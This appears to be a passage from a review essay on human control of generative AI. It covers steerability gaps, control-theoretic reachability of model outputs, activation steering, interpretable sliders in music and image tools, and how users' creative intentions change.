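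The copying task also differs from most creative work. It is too strict a test in one respect, because the formula r(x) = −d(g, x) penalises every departure from one particular picture. The bookseller does not care how many bricks are in the wall behind her heron, and many different pictures might please her equally. The test is also too lenient, because participants had a finished picture in front of them and she has only an idea. The decomposition can handle her case, since a reward function may give many pictures the same top score, but it assumes that her scores stay the same while she works.

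*AtelierEval* (2026) provides evidence that copying a picture and carrying out a brief are different skills. It compares people with language models at writing prompts for GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI image model. When asked to satisfy a list of constraints, skilled people scored 81.5 and no language model reached 50. When asked to imitate a given picture, language models with expert instructions scored 76.1 per cent and human experts 70.4. A test based on imitation would therefore rank prompt writers in the wrong order for anyone with a brief to fulfil. Novices scored 62.8 on the constraint tasks, less than the 69.6 from pasting the task description straight into the image model, so the size of a steerability gap evidently depends on the user as well as the model.

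### Newer models

Image models have become better at following instructions since these experiments. For *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), a tester gave ChatGPT three chances to produce each of a series of odd pictures. It failed on 11 of them in November 2024 and did much better, though not perfectly, by July 2025. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), people using Google's Nano Banana to create textures had good control when they could describe the target, but complained that "it is difficult to imagine the result until it is generated". None of the newer studies described here had people try to copy a picture that the model itself had made, so the size of the steerability gap in 2026 models is unknown, and the 60 per cent figure should not be applied to them.

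The evidence on language models is less encouraging. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) reports that asking a model to change one property of a text, such as its reading difficulty, also changed others. These side effects were severe in every model tested, including GPT-4.1, and more elaborate prompts helped only a little. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that control weakens steadily as the goal becomes more specific. Both studies scored the outputs automatically, and the second had no people steering the models, so they show how models respond to an instruction but not how well users can correct the models.

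People still leave details out of their prompts. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 people recreated photographs with Gemini 3.1 Flash Image over 456 rounds. Participants could look at the photograph for as long as they liked, and their opening prompts had a median length of 74 words. An assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and wrote the final prompt from the answers. The researchers had trained one version of this assistant by hiding details from full descriptions of photographs and rewarding it for each detail it recovered from a simulated user. The trained version's questions improved the picture's similarity to the photograph about twice as much as the untrained version's did (0.016 against 0.0085), and people answered fewer of them (2.8 on average instead of 4.9).

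This assistant rewrites the prompt, as GPT-4 did for DALL-E 3, but asks the user questions first. The trained version had no reliable advantage when people answered one question or none, which suggests that the benefit came from their answers rather than from better guessing. The gains were small, and only software was used to evaluate them. The targets were real photographs, so either gap might explain any remaining difference. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people who delegate a task often have uncertain or changing preferences. Having a target photograph on the screen removes that difficulty.

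In *PaperBanana-Interact* (2026), researchers made diagrams for papers they had worked on, pursuing their own goals. They were more satisfied with the final diagram than with the first, but they could stop once they felt satisfied, so a higher final rating is unsurprising.

In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), Wen, Hegemann and colleagues gave 128 people a type of design, such as a logo or a bedroom, and let them decide what it should look like. Half wrote and revised prompts themselves. The other half answered a program's questions about one feature at a time, with a picture for each possible answer. The program selected questions whose answers were hardest to predict and would affect the picture most. People who answered these questions rated the match between result and intention at 21.8 points out of 28, compared with 18.2 for those who wrote their own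 prompts, and reported no more effort.

One participant began with 21 words about a large, bright bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. The final prompt had 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and lights under the furniture, none of which the participant had mentioned at the start. Across the study, people rejected all the suggested answers in favour of their own less than 5 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues think the suggestions may have covered what most people wanted, or typing an alternative may have been too much trouble. If the second explanation is right, some of the higher ratings would reflect people adopting the program's ideas as their own.

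## Which outputs can be reached at all

Some people who cannot get the picture they want from a model may be searching for a prompt that does not exist. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and cruise control, has methods for checking whether one exists. In control theory, people control a system if they can bring its output to a chosen value by acting on its inputs, whatever state the system starts in. Under this definition, it does not matter who chose the value or why.

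*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply this idea to language models. It argues that for any meaning, some prompt can lead a well-trained model there, though perhaps only with a small probability. It therefore adds a stricter notion, which requires the model to reach the meaning almost certainly. The paper is mainly concerned with adversaries who steer a chatbot somewhere undesirable, and a small probability may be enough for an adversary who can keep trying. A user who wants one particular result needs something closer to the stricter notion.

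### A conversation as a control process

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) describes a conversation with a language or image model in terms of states, inputs and readouts. The state starts as the opening text x₀, and after t turns it is the model's latest text or picture, xₜ. The input uₜ is what the user does at turn t, usually writing a prompt. A readout h measures one property of the state, such as the number of cars in a picture, and gives the value yₜ = h(xₜ).

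The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given opening:

R(x₀, t) = {y : there are inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ for which yₜ = y}

The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening. A single opening could empty this set, so Cheng and colleagues also accept values reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings. In their example, a conversation can open with "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" or nothing. The model can produce sentences of length 2, 3, 5 and 8, each from three of the four openings, though not always the same three. With α = 0.25, all four lengths belong to the controllable set.

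Neither definition requires the model to do what the user asks. If a request for two herons always produced ten, and a request for ten always produced two, both numbers would be reachable, and anyone who knew about the swap could get either. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure calibration separately, by checking whether higher requests lead to higher outputs, whether the relation is linear, and how far the output is from the request on average.

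### Bins and samples

A formality score can be any number from 0 to 1, but a model that answers typed prompts without randomness can produce only some of those values, with gaps between them. It is therefore pointless to ask whether the model can hit exactly 0.333…, and treating the whole range between the lowest and highest observed scores as reachable would include values it never produces. Cheng and colleagues divide the range into N bins and check which bins the outputs fall into. In their tests, each formality bin was 0.1 wide.

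They then draw inputs at random, run m conversations and record the bins. Consider a bin that receives at least a share p of all outputs. One conversation misses it with a probability of at most 1 − p, and m independent conversations all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this chance below δ, the researchers need

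m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

conversations. The N is there because m conversations cannot fill more than m bins.

Suppose the readout is the number of herons in a picture, from 1 to 20, so N = 20. With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the second term is log(0.0025)/log(0.95), or about 116.8, so 117 conversations are enough. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the model works. In a check on Gemma3-4B, a small language model from Google, the formula gave 104 conversations, but about 40 would have been enough.

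The guarantee is only that, with 95 per cent confidence, the 117 conversations will include every number of herons that appears in at least 5 per cent of outputs, given how the researchers drew their inputs. If one conversation in a hundred leads to 17 herons, there is a 31 per cent chance that none of the 117 will show them, and the formula doesn't count this as an error. A skilled user may also know a phrase outside the sample that produces a number the researchers missed. Cheng and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not apply to other inputs, readouts or openings.

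For the controllable set, the researchers also have to sample openings. They need at least

k ≥ log(ε·δ′) / log(1 − α)

of them, where ε is the amount of wrongly included material they will tolerate and δ′ is the chance of exceeding it. With α = 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, k is 57. The reachable set for each opening must then be very reliable. If each had only 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed confidence in the combined result would fall to about 5 per cent.

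The procedure keeps only the bins that the model reached from every sampled opening, which is stricter than the definition. A bin that is reachable from 92 per cent of openings belongs to the controllable set when α = 0.1, but with 57 sampled openings the procedure would keep it less than 1 per cent of the time. In the greetings example, it would drop all four lengths. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate never leaves out a bin that belongs in the set, but this cannot be right if the procedure works as they describe. Their bound guards against overestimating a model's controllability, but not against underestimating it.

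### Formality, word length and the number of objects

In the main experiment, a program prompted three small language models to write a story with a randomly chosen degree of formality. A separate neural network scored the story's formality. If the score was wrong, an automatic message gave the model the requested and actual scores and indicated whether the text was too formal or too informal. Each conversation opened with an unrelated remark written by another model and could last up to five turns.

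With no examples in the prompt, none of the three models could cover the whole range, and all tended to produce formal text. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), an overview of control theory for generative models, reports that Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered barely half the range after five turns. It describes the rest as provably unreachable by any admissible sequence of interventions. This claim is too strong because the program used only one form of request and one form of complaint. Cheng and colleagues had checked that some input could produce the requested scores, including both extremes. When they put five short sample texts with formality scores in the prompt, Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn.

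Alibaba's Qwen3-4B did so as well, with a typical miss of only 0.09. For these two models, five examples and a single turn worked better than five turns of feedback without examples. For Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, the feedback helped more. Feedback did not make the models settle on the target either. They often overshot it, although each message included how far off they were.

Cheng and colleagues gave the same models three other tasks. The table lists how much of the requested range was in the controllable set when the prompt included five examples.

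| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Not all | All | All |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | Less than 80% | Less than 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | Not both | Both | Not both |

Success at one task did not predict success at another. Gemma3-4B could vary the formality of a text but could not produce both even and odd numbers from enough of the openings. SmolLM3-3B usually produced the right kind of number but still failed the test, because a model can have a high average and still never produce one of the two kinds from some openings. All the models had trouble with long words, and Qwen3-4B often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". The prompt may have contributed, because it presented "Stop redistribution!" as a sentence whose words average exactly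 10 letters, when they average 9.

Larger models did better. Among versions of Qwen with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the controllable set for formality kept growing with size, but calibration improved little beyond 4 billion. Without examples, even the largest version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. None of these models is close in size to the leading commercial ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how controllable the commercial models are.

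The image models started from a blank state each time, so these tests measure which outputs they can reach from that one starting state. One test requested between 0 and 20 objects, across 80 everyday kinds. The best model, FLUX-s, generally produced more objects when more were requested (correlation above 0.9), but its count was typically off by 3.5. When asked to put an object in a corner or in the centre, the models tended to put it in the centre. FLUX-s could place objects in all five positions but often used the wrong one.

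Colour saturation is the clearest example of why calibration matters. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, could produce every level of saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Someone who wanted a pale picture would have to find the right number by trial and error, as with Akten's fader whose effect nobody can work out.

### Four places to act

A prompt is only one way to influence a model. Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish four levels at which a controller can act, each nested inside the next.

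A generative model can be controlled at four levels. At the token level, the innermost, the model combines information from the fragments of a text or picture, and its designers decide how strongly an early word can influence a late one. At the depth level, the model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through its layers, and a controller can alter them on the way. At the generation level, the model repeatedly adds a word fragment or removes some noise, and a controller can intervene at every step. At the interaction level, the outermost, someone sends a prompt, looks at the result and sends another.

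A user of an ordinary chatbot or image service can normally act only on the interaction level, apart from any settings the product offers. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider this level the hardest to govern because the controller cannot see or change the model's internal state. If the bookseller ran an open model on her own computer, she could also use software that acts on the depth and generation levels. To change the token level, she would usually need a model that was built differently.

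Control at the depth level can be very precise. In one method that they describe, a sensor estimates a feature such as negativity from the activations h:

ζ = Wᵀh + b

The numbers W and b come from examples with known degrees of the feature. The user sets an allowed band for ζ. Inside the band the controller does nothing, and if ζ rises above the upper limit ζₘₐₓ, it adds

u = (ζₘₐₓ − ζ)·W / ‖W‖²

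to the activations, which is the smallest change that brings the estimate back to the limit. This made the language model Llama-3-8B less negative while its text stayed about as natural. In a simulator, the same method slowed a robot down without making it fail more often.

Such a controller can put the model into internal states that no prompt can produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering does. Prompts consist of separate symbols, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and steering will almost certainly move the activations to somewhere between those points. The researchers also searched for matching prompts in three language models and found none. They conclude that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, but this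 goes further than the proof, which covers only exact equality of the internal numbers. A model can turn many slightly different internal states into the same word, so a user who can only type may still get the same text, but has no guarantee of it.

### When the controller is not a person

An output can be reachable through an input that no one would ever find. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that, for almost all settings of the weights, a diffusion model that adds no randomness after the initial noise can produce any output, including the bookseller's perfect heron, from some initial noise. But the proof gives no practical way to find that noise, and Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that finding it may not be computationally feasible. The proof also doesn't imply that any seed would generate the noise. A model can therefore have no producibility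 gap and still have a large steerability gap.

They also made GPT-2, an early language model, output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained. To do so, they fed it specially computed numbers in place of words. Their result for language models does not extend to typed prompts.

Text prompts can be just as remote from anything a person would write. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for short prompts that would make a language model continue each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages with a chosen word fragment. With prompts of at most ten fragments, they obtained the correct continuation 97 per cent of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the most to the least likely, the figure for the model Falcon-7b was 46 per cent, and sometimes four fragments or fewer made the least likely continuation the most likely. Search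 programs found these prompts, which did not have to make sense. The 46 per cent is a minimum, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists, but it may be far higher than what people could achieve by writing prompts themselves.

The steering can also be automatic. Amo Alonso and Pavone say that the controller at the interaction level could be a human user or another AI agent, and the mathematics is the same for both. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a program drew the targets at random and wrote the feedback, so Qwen3-4B's full marks for formality involved no user's intention. Automated steering can still be under human control, as when a driver chooses the speed for cruise control. But the tracking condition requires the target to respond to a person's reasons, and a controllable set doesn't show whether it does. If a developer fixed a band for gentleness at the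 depth level, the illustrator's model would be under excellent control in the engineer's sense, but the developer would have that control, not the illustrator.

A readout can also fail to measure what the person cares about. In the formality task, the prompt asked for a story. When the target was 25.65 per cent formality, Qwen3-4B's final output was "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24 per cent and counted as a success. When the target was 96.31 per cent, it first produced instructions for writing a formal narrative and then several versions of "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once". These failed only because they were about three points too formal. None of the texts was a story, but the readout did not measure whether they were.

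The number of conversations needed grows quickly as readouts are added. Six unrelated properties with ten bins each make a million combined bins, and the formula requires at least as many conversations as there are bins. Cheng and colleagues suggest using very coarse bins in such cases, such as just "safe" and "unsafe". That may suit a company that wants to keep its chatbot from insulting anyone, but the illustrator would learn almost nothing about whether she could get the fox she wants if foxes were only sorted into acceptable and unacceptable.

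A person can pass all of these tests and still lack meaningful control. In Horowitz and Scharre's example, a person sits in a room and, whenever a bulb lights up, presses a button that fires a weapon. The person can reach both values of the readout, fired and not fired, at any time, and the weapon follows the button perfectly.

A person can have meaningful control without full controllability. The outcome they want must be reachable through inputs they could plausibly find, but the other possible outcomes may not matter to them. The illustrator needs one good picture of a fox, and if a conversation goes badly, she can start a new one. A guarantee that holds for nearly every opening matters much more to a company whose chatbot must stay polite whatever a customer says first.

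## Whether a person understands what each control does

Most pianists know what will happen if they strike a key harder, even though they could not explain why a string produces overtones. A physicist who can explain the overtones may be unable to play a scale. Feeling in control is different from being able to foresee the effects of one's actions. A pianist with stage fright may foresee every note and still not feel in control. Now suppose somebody moves a slider marked "warmth" in an image program and likes the warmer picture that appears, but the slider does nothing because of a programming error, and the picture changed only because the program used a new seed. This person feels in control but cannot foresee the effect of any action.

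Most of the conditions proposed for meaningful human control require foresight, which the pianist has. Akten's predictability condition requires it directly, though he also mentions a feeling of control. Tracing requires someone to understand what the system can do and what its use may lead to, much of which people can learn by using it. Tracking does not depend on anyone's understanding or feelings. The dead slider fails the tracking condition because the picture would have been the same wherever the user had set it.

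Theory still helps people foresee what practice does not reveal. The hospital illustrator can find out by experiment what the word "gentle" does to her foxes, but she will not foresee that one of them may be a near copy of another artist's work unless she knows that models can reproduce their training pictures.

Researchers in explainable AI try to make models understandable to people, usually by giving reasons for a decision such as a diagnosis. Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *XAIxArts Manifesto*, call for a less technical idea of explanation in the arts. *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (2026) describes explanation as understanding how to work with a model in action. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier (2025), in *Explainability-in-Action*, distinguish behavioural understanding, a mental model of how inputs lead to outputs, from theoretical understanding of a system's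 parts. They value explanations that help artists get the results they want, but think artists often need some theoretical understanding to take a model beyond its original design. They also worry that the constant supply of new models encourages people to try many without getting to know any of them.

### Four labelled dials for Irish tunes

*Exploring XAI for the Arts* (Bryan-Kinns, Banar and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 87 papers on AI music and found that in 76 of them a person could not reliably tell what the system had done with their input. The researchers then tried to do better with MeasureVAE, a variational autoencoder that generates single bars of melody. Its encoder network compresses a bar into a latent vector of 256 numbers, and its decoder network turns the numbers back into a bar. Changing only one of the numbers usually makes no noticeable difference.

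To make four of the numbers usable, the researchers added a penalty while training the model on 20,000 Irish folk tunes. For note density, the program compared pairs of bars, i and j:

penalty = average of [tanh(zᵢ − zⱼ) − sgn(aᵢ − aⱼ)]²

Here z is the latent number that should control density, and a is the number of notes in the bar. If bar i has eight notes and bar j has three, the sgn term is 1. The tanh term maps the difference between zᵢ and zⱼ to the range from −1 to 1, so the penalty is small only if zᵢ is well above zⱼ. Over many pairs, the network learns to give denser bars higher values of z. Three more penalties tied other latent numbers to rhythmic complexity, to note range (the distance from the lowest note to the highest) and to the average jump between neighbouring notes.

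The penalty considers which bar has more notes, but not how many more. A musician who turns up the density dial can therefore expect more notes, but won't know how many more. The researchers scored how well each dial's value predicted its property. Range and density scored 0.99, jumps 0.91 and rhythmic complexity 0.80. Without the penalties, all four dials scored below 0.001.

In an online demonstration, a visitor drags a dot across two labelled pads, hears the new bar at once, and can compare it with the original. A second version has pads for the untrained numbers, and moving the dot there has no significant effect on the tune, like moving one of Akten's useless faders. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues had not yet tested the demonstration with musicians, so the scores indicate only what someone could learn about the controls.

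Changing one control can also change other musical properties. Bryan-Kinns, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Variational Auto-Encoder Architectures, Configurations, and Datasets for Generative Music Explainable AI*, found that raising the note range in MeasureVAE also tended to make the jumps between notes larger (rank correlation 0.286), and that raising the density tended to make the rhythm more complex (0.341). These links were weaker, at 0.154 and 0.178, in another design that removes these properties from the latent vector and gives them to the decoder separately. However, that design correctly reproduced only 95.0 per cent of the symbols in unfamiliar tunes, against 99.5 per cent for MeasureVAE. No design could make the range and jump controls fully independent, because the average jump in a bar can never exceed the bar's range.

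### Directions, sliders and features

The bookseller cannot add penalties to a finished model that she has downloaded, but she can look for a useful direction in its latent space. She could generate a few hundred herons, sort them into large and small, and average the latent vectors of each group. Adding part of the difference to a new vector should enlarge the bird:

z′ = z + μ(z̄_large − z̄_small)

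Bryan-Kinns and colleagues use the same calculation to vary tunes, with μ between −0.5 and 0.5. The user can predict that a higher μ will produce a larger heron. But if most of the large herons in her sample stood under dark skies, the difference between the averages includes the skies, so a higher μ will darken them too. Software can also find the directions in which latent vectors vary most, without anyone sorting the pictures first. Someone then has to look at examples and name each direction, and the name is only a guess about how that direction will affect other pictures.

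In a diffusion model, where the latent vector begins as noise, developers can instead train a small set of changes to the weights, Δθ, that moves pictures from one description towards another, say from "dry street" to "flooded street". A slider α then sets how much of the change to apply:

θ′ = θ + α·Δθ

With the prompt and seed fixed, the bookseller can expect deeper water as α rises. The same slider should also work for her next picture, so she can gain experience with it. But Δθ may also add whatever tends to accompany floods in the training pictures, such as boats or grey light. A very high α can spoil the whole image.

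Interpretable features are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something visible, such as feathers. *Automating Generative Deep Learning for Artistic Purposes* (Berns, Broad and colleagues, 2021) describes network bending, in which artists find such features and insert filters that alter them while the picture is forming. Because a feature for feathers is active mainly where there are feathers, a person can predict where and how the picture will change. But the label "feathers" may be incomplete. If the feature also responds to leaves, altering it will change the trees in the picture as well as the bird.

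Abuzuraiq and Pasquier built software that lets artists bend a diffusion model without labels. An artist picks a layer, rotates or scales the numbers passing through it, and compares the result with the unbent picture from the same seed. Another tool slightly shifts the numbers that represent the prompt. The first results will surprise artists, but the researchers expect them to develop an intuition for what each part does. They have not tested this in a user study.

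### Can people use the dials?

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people can use such dials. Participants saw a target and moved five sliders to make their own picture match it by at least 90 per cent. One model made simple shapes, with separate sliders for the kind of shape, its size, its rotation, its horizontal position and its vertical position. An ordinary autoencoder made the same shapes from five entangled sliders, each affecting several properties. Fifteen people solved 75 per cent of the tasks with the separate sliders and 15 per cent with the entangled ones. For graphs of wavy lines, another fifteen people solved 83 per cent with separate sliders and 34 per cent with entangled ones. The results for a variational autoencoder without labelled dials fell between those of the other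 two models. One person found two of its sliders harder to use than separate horizontal and vertical ones because each moved the shape diagonally.

Other participants compared a picture with examples to guess whether a hidden slider was set low, medium or high. They also rated the statement "The dial makes sense", and their ratings were almost identical for the separate and entangled sliders. People who thought aloud said they had matched the pictures by eye, without trying to work out what the slider meant. In the target task, however, people rated the entangled sliders as clearly harder than the separate ones (6.9 out of 7 against 4.2 for the shapes). Their ratings were informative once they had tried to reach a goal and seen themselves fail.

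Reproducing a target picture doesn't prove that a person can predict what each control will do. *GANSlider* (2022) reports that people can reproduce a target picture with blank sliders by adjusting them one after another. Previews of each slider's effect made their choices more selective. Without previews, people only have to recognise the right result when it appears, as they do when choosing among variations of a picture.

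### Steering tools for novice composers

For *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (2020), Louie, Coenen and colleagues first watched 11 novices use a model that completes four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The model filled in so many notes at once that people could not find the one that sounded wrong. One person wrote a dark, suspenseful motif, but the model returned something suited to "an upscale restaurant".

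The researchers then built Cococo, an editor that lets people choose which voice and which stretch of music the model will fill in. It offers several alternatives and has sliders from similar to different, from conventional to surprising, and from happy to sad. The sliders work without retraining the model. For the happy–sad slider, the program finds the most likely major or minor chord at each moment, gives its notes extra weight, and multiplies:

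adjusted probability ∝ model's probability × slider's weight

Suppose the model gives E a probability of 60 per cent, E flat 30 per cent and F 10 per cent, over a harmony in which E would sound happy and E flat sad. If a sad setting multiplies these probabilities by 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the results are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01. When these are scaled to add up to 1, E flat has a probability of about 62 per cent and E about 35 per cent. The composer can predict that the passage will tend to sound sadder, but a happy note will still appear about a third of the time.

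Twenty-one people who played an instrument but had little or no training in composition each wrote one piece with Cococo and one with a plain editor, in varying order, to match a picture card. They had 15 minutes for each and then rated both on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Cococo | Plain editor |
|---|---|---|
| The system was controllable | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| The system was comprehensible | 5.3 | 3.2 |
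| Self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability) | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| The composition was mine | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| The composition was unique | 5.1 | 5.0 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Louie and colleagues could not fully separate the sliders' effect from the effect of simply having more controls. One participant felt ownership because the options were available, whether or not they used them.

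How people used the tools is better evidence of whether they could predict a control's effect. One composer moved the similarity slider to its limit, got four identical results, and then moved it back gradually to learn what each position did. Others expected the "surprising" setting to produce faster or denser notes, which it sometimes did, but not systematically, because the slider controls only how readily the program picks unlikely notes. When results disappointed them, several people blamed their own opening notes but could not tell whether those notes or the model had caused the problem.

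### What listeners heard

*Expressive Communication* (Louie, Engel and Huang, 2021) also had people who had not written the music judge it. Twenty-six composers tried to convey the words and imagery of a card, such as one about fear, in about 15 seconds of piano music. In one comparison, the model stayed the same and the interface changed. With the plain interface, composers picked one of ten random phrases. With the steering interface, they built a phrase from three chunks, choosing among several options for each, and could ask for qualities such as a lower pitch or a slower tempo. In the other comparison, everyone used the plain interface with two models in turn, one of which produced more coherent music. Twenty listeners then heard each composer's pairs of pieces and judged which better evoked the card, on a scale from −2 to 2.

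| Average gain | From the steering interface | From the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Composer's feeling of control | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Composer's feeling of ownership | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Composer's rating of how well the piece expressed the card | 0.4 (not significant) | 0.6 (not significant) |
| Listeners' preference for how well it evoked the card | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The interface made composers feel far more in control, while the better model hardly changed how much control they felt. Yet listeners noticed improvements of similar size from both. Asking only about control would therefore have greatly underrated the model's contribution to what the music conveyed. The composers' own ratings of expression may have missed a real but small gain, because 26 people are too few to reveal one. The listeners' result is also less certain than it looks, because their hundreds of judgments covered only 26 pairs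 of pieces for the interface and 25 for the model.

Some of the gain from the steering interface could come from giving composers more phrases to choose from. Picking one of ten openings and then twice picking one of five continuations gives access to 250 phrases instead of 10. Requests for lower or slower music also worked by selection, since the program discarded chunks that did not fit.

The results for separate cards suggest that controls are most valuable when a person wants something the model would seldom produce unprompted. For sadness and curiosity, steered pieces did no better than the best of ten random ones, because the model readily produced such music. Steering helped with fear and conflict, which did not suit the model's steady, tuneful style. One composer conveyed fear with a slow, quiet opening and a faster, much lower ending. A study that sets only easy goals will therefore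 miss the value of controls.

### Sliders that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When a setting did not do what they expected, users often held themselves responsible, as some novices using Cococo did.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the experiment with 762 people and found a much smaller effect. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that shuffled them at random, and others had no slider. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the earlier study. Only 28 per cent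 of the people with the fake slider touched it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control was 12 per cent instead of 8.

That gain is small, but the working slider's estimated effect was no larger. The researchers could not have identified the working slider from a questionnaire about control. The comparison is limited because people chose whether to use the slider, and a minute is hardly enough to check whether posts have become more popular. A slider's effect is usually easier to check in a generated picture, especially if the seed stays the same. If the seed changes with every attempt, each picture will look different whatever the slider does, and the user can easily think the slider caused the change.

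In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people who believed that AI would support them expected to perform better, but after using the system they rated their workload and its usability no differently. The support did not exist, yet most of them still reported noticing it.

### Agency, ownership and authorship

*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes a tool that shows how it has interpreted a prompt before it generates anything. If a user asks for a picture of a cats' party, the tool draws a diagram of the things the user mentioned and the things it has added, which might include a table or, on its boldest setting, a disco ball. The user can delete the disco ball, answer questions or leave a choice to the tool. This makes it easier to predict what the picture will contain, although two participants found that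 they could not convey in words the visual style they had in mind.

Eight of the researchers' colleagues tried the tool for half an hour and rated its effect on a scale where 3 meant no change. The average ratings were 4.09 for agency and 3.89 for control, but only 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. One participant had chosen among the program's suggestions at every step and by the end no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted. Another considered themselves the author regardless of the tool. The averages are weak evidence because the study had only eight participants and no comparison group, but the comments show that a person can direct every step and still not regard the result as their own.

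The word "control" means different things to different people. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of AI co-writing, some writers associated control with giving the system explicit commands, some with influencing it more implicitly, and others with keeping their usual way of writing, above all by editing. Two writers could therefore rate their control the same while thinking of different parts of the work. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) adds that a tool's novelty can bias what people say about it.

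Questionnaires are still the obvious way to measure feelings, such as whether people feel ownership or whether the same people find one interface more controllable than another. To find out whether people understand a control, researchers have to test their predictions. They could ask the bookseller to describe how two herons made from the same seed will differ if the "flood" slider is set low for one and high for the other, then show her both and ask which is which. If the slider did nothing, she would be guessing, and would get at least nine out of ten pairs right only about 1 per cent of the time. Her description would show whether she had also foreseen the boats.

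## Creative intentions that change during the work

The tracking condition seems to require that people already have reasons for the system to respond to, but they may have very few at the start of a creative job. The bookseller could predict exactly what the "flood" slider does and still not know how deep she wants the water. She may find out only when she sees a heron standing knee-deep in it.

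*Design Generative AI for Practitioners* (Peng, Mackay and Koch, 2026) uses an older description of design as a "reflective conversation with materials", a process that seldom goes straight from concept to execution. In interviews for *reComposer* (2026), two of three specialists in image generation said that users work out their goal from what the model produces.

In *Intent Elicitation in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity*, Kreminski and Chung (2024) explain why software often misreads users' intentions. Some people know what they want but type only part of it. Others are stuck on one narrow way of reaching a broader goal, so their actions conceal the goal. Still others do not yet know what they want, so no prompt could express it. All three groups might type the same prompt, so Kreminski and Chung conclude that the software has to ask users about their intentions.

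Kreminski and Chung's storytelling program, Patchwork, asks open questions about an invented world, such as whether a cat pirate retires or dies at sea. Users can answer a question, delete it, or have the program answer it. Patchwork also offers variations to keep or delete, and asks a new question only after users have added enough material of their own. In informal tests, people rarely arrived with a developed idea and often responded best when the program drew one out of them. Kreminski and Chung call this "intent co-construction". They recognise that a question can also introduce an idea. For example, "Why don't Snow and Abilene get along?" implies a conflict between two characters before any user has decided that there is one.

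The same problem affects the question-asking program that Wen and colleagues tested on logos and bedrooms. Its mathematics assumes that each user has a fixed but hidden intention, θ*, and it looks for the prompt

x* = arg max E[U(y, θ*)]

which gives the best average fit U between the resulting pictures y and that intention. Yet Wen and colleagues also report that the questions helped people discover preferences they could not put into words at first. If a question changes θ*, the program has moved the target it was looking for.

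### Cao's argument

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, adapts meaningful human control to intentions that change. The argument runs as follows:

1. A picture can be original, valuable and moving without any particular person having acted as its creator.
2. The amount of manual work, the degree of automation, the source of the first idea and the right to make the final selection do not settle whether somebody did. One person may write many prompts and only react to what the system offers, while another leaves the execution to it but decides the theme, the standards and the structure.
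3. What matters is whether the person's judgments and reasons shaped the work as it developed.
4. Tracking is a suitable test, because it concerns reasons and not the number of clicks.
5. In creative work, however, reasons often form, change or disappear as the person reacts to what the system produces.
6. Tracking must therefore follow the reasons as they change, instead of comparing the result with the initial intention.

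The last step departs less from the classical account than Cao suggests. If a passenger changes her destination halfway and the car follows, it has tracked her reasons, and the original definition does not require those reasons to stay fixed. The real difficulty is that an image model helps form the reasons it then responds to. A car with the same influence could always track its passengers' reasons by making them want to go wherever the roads were easiest.

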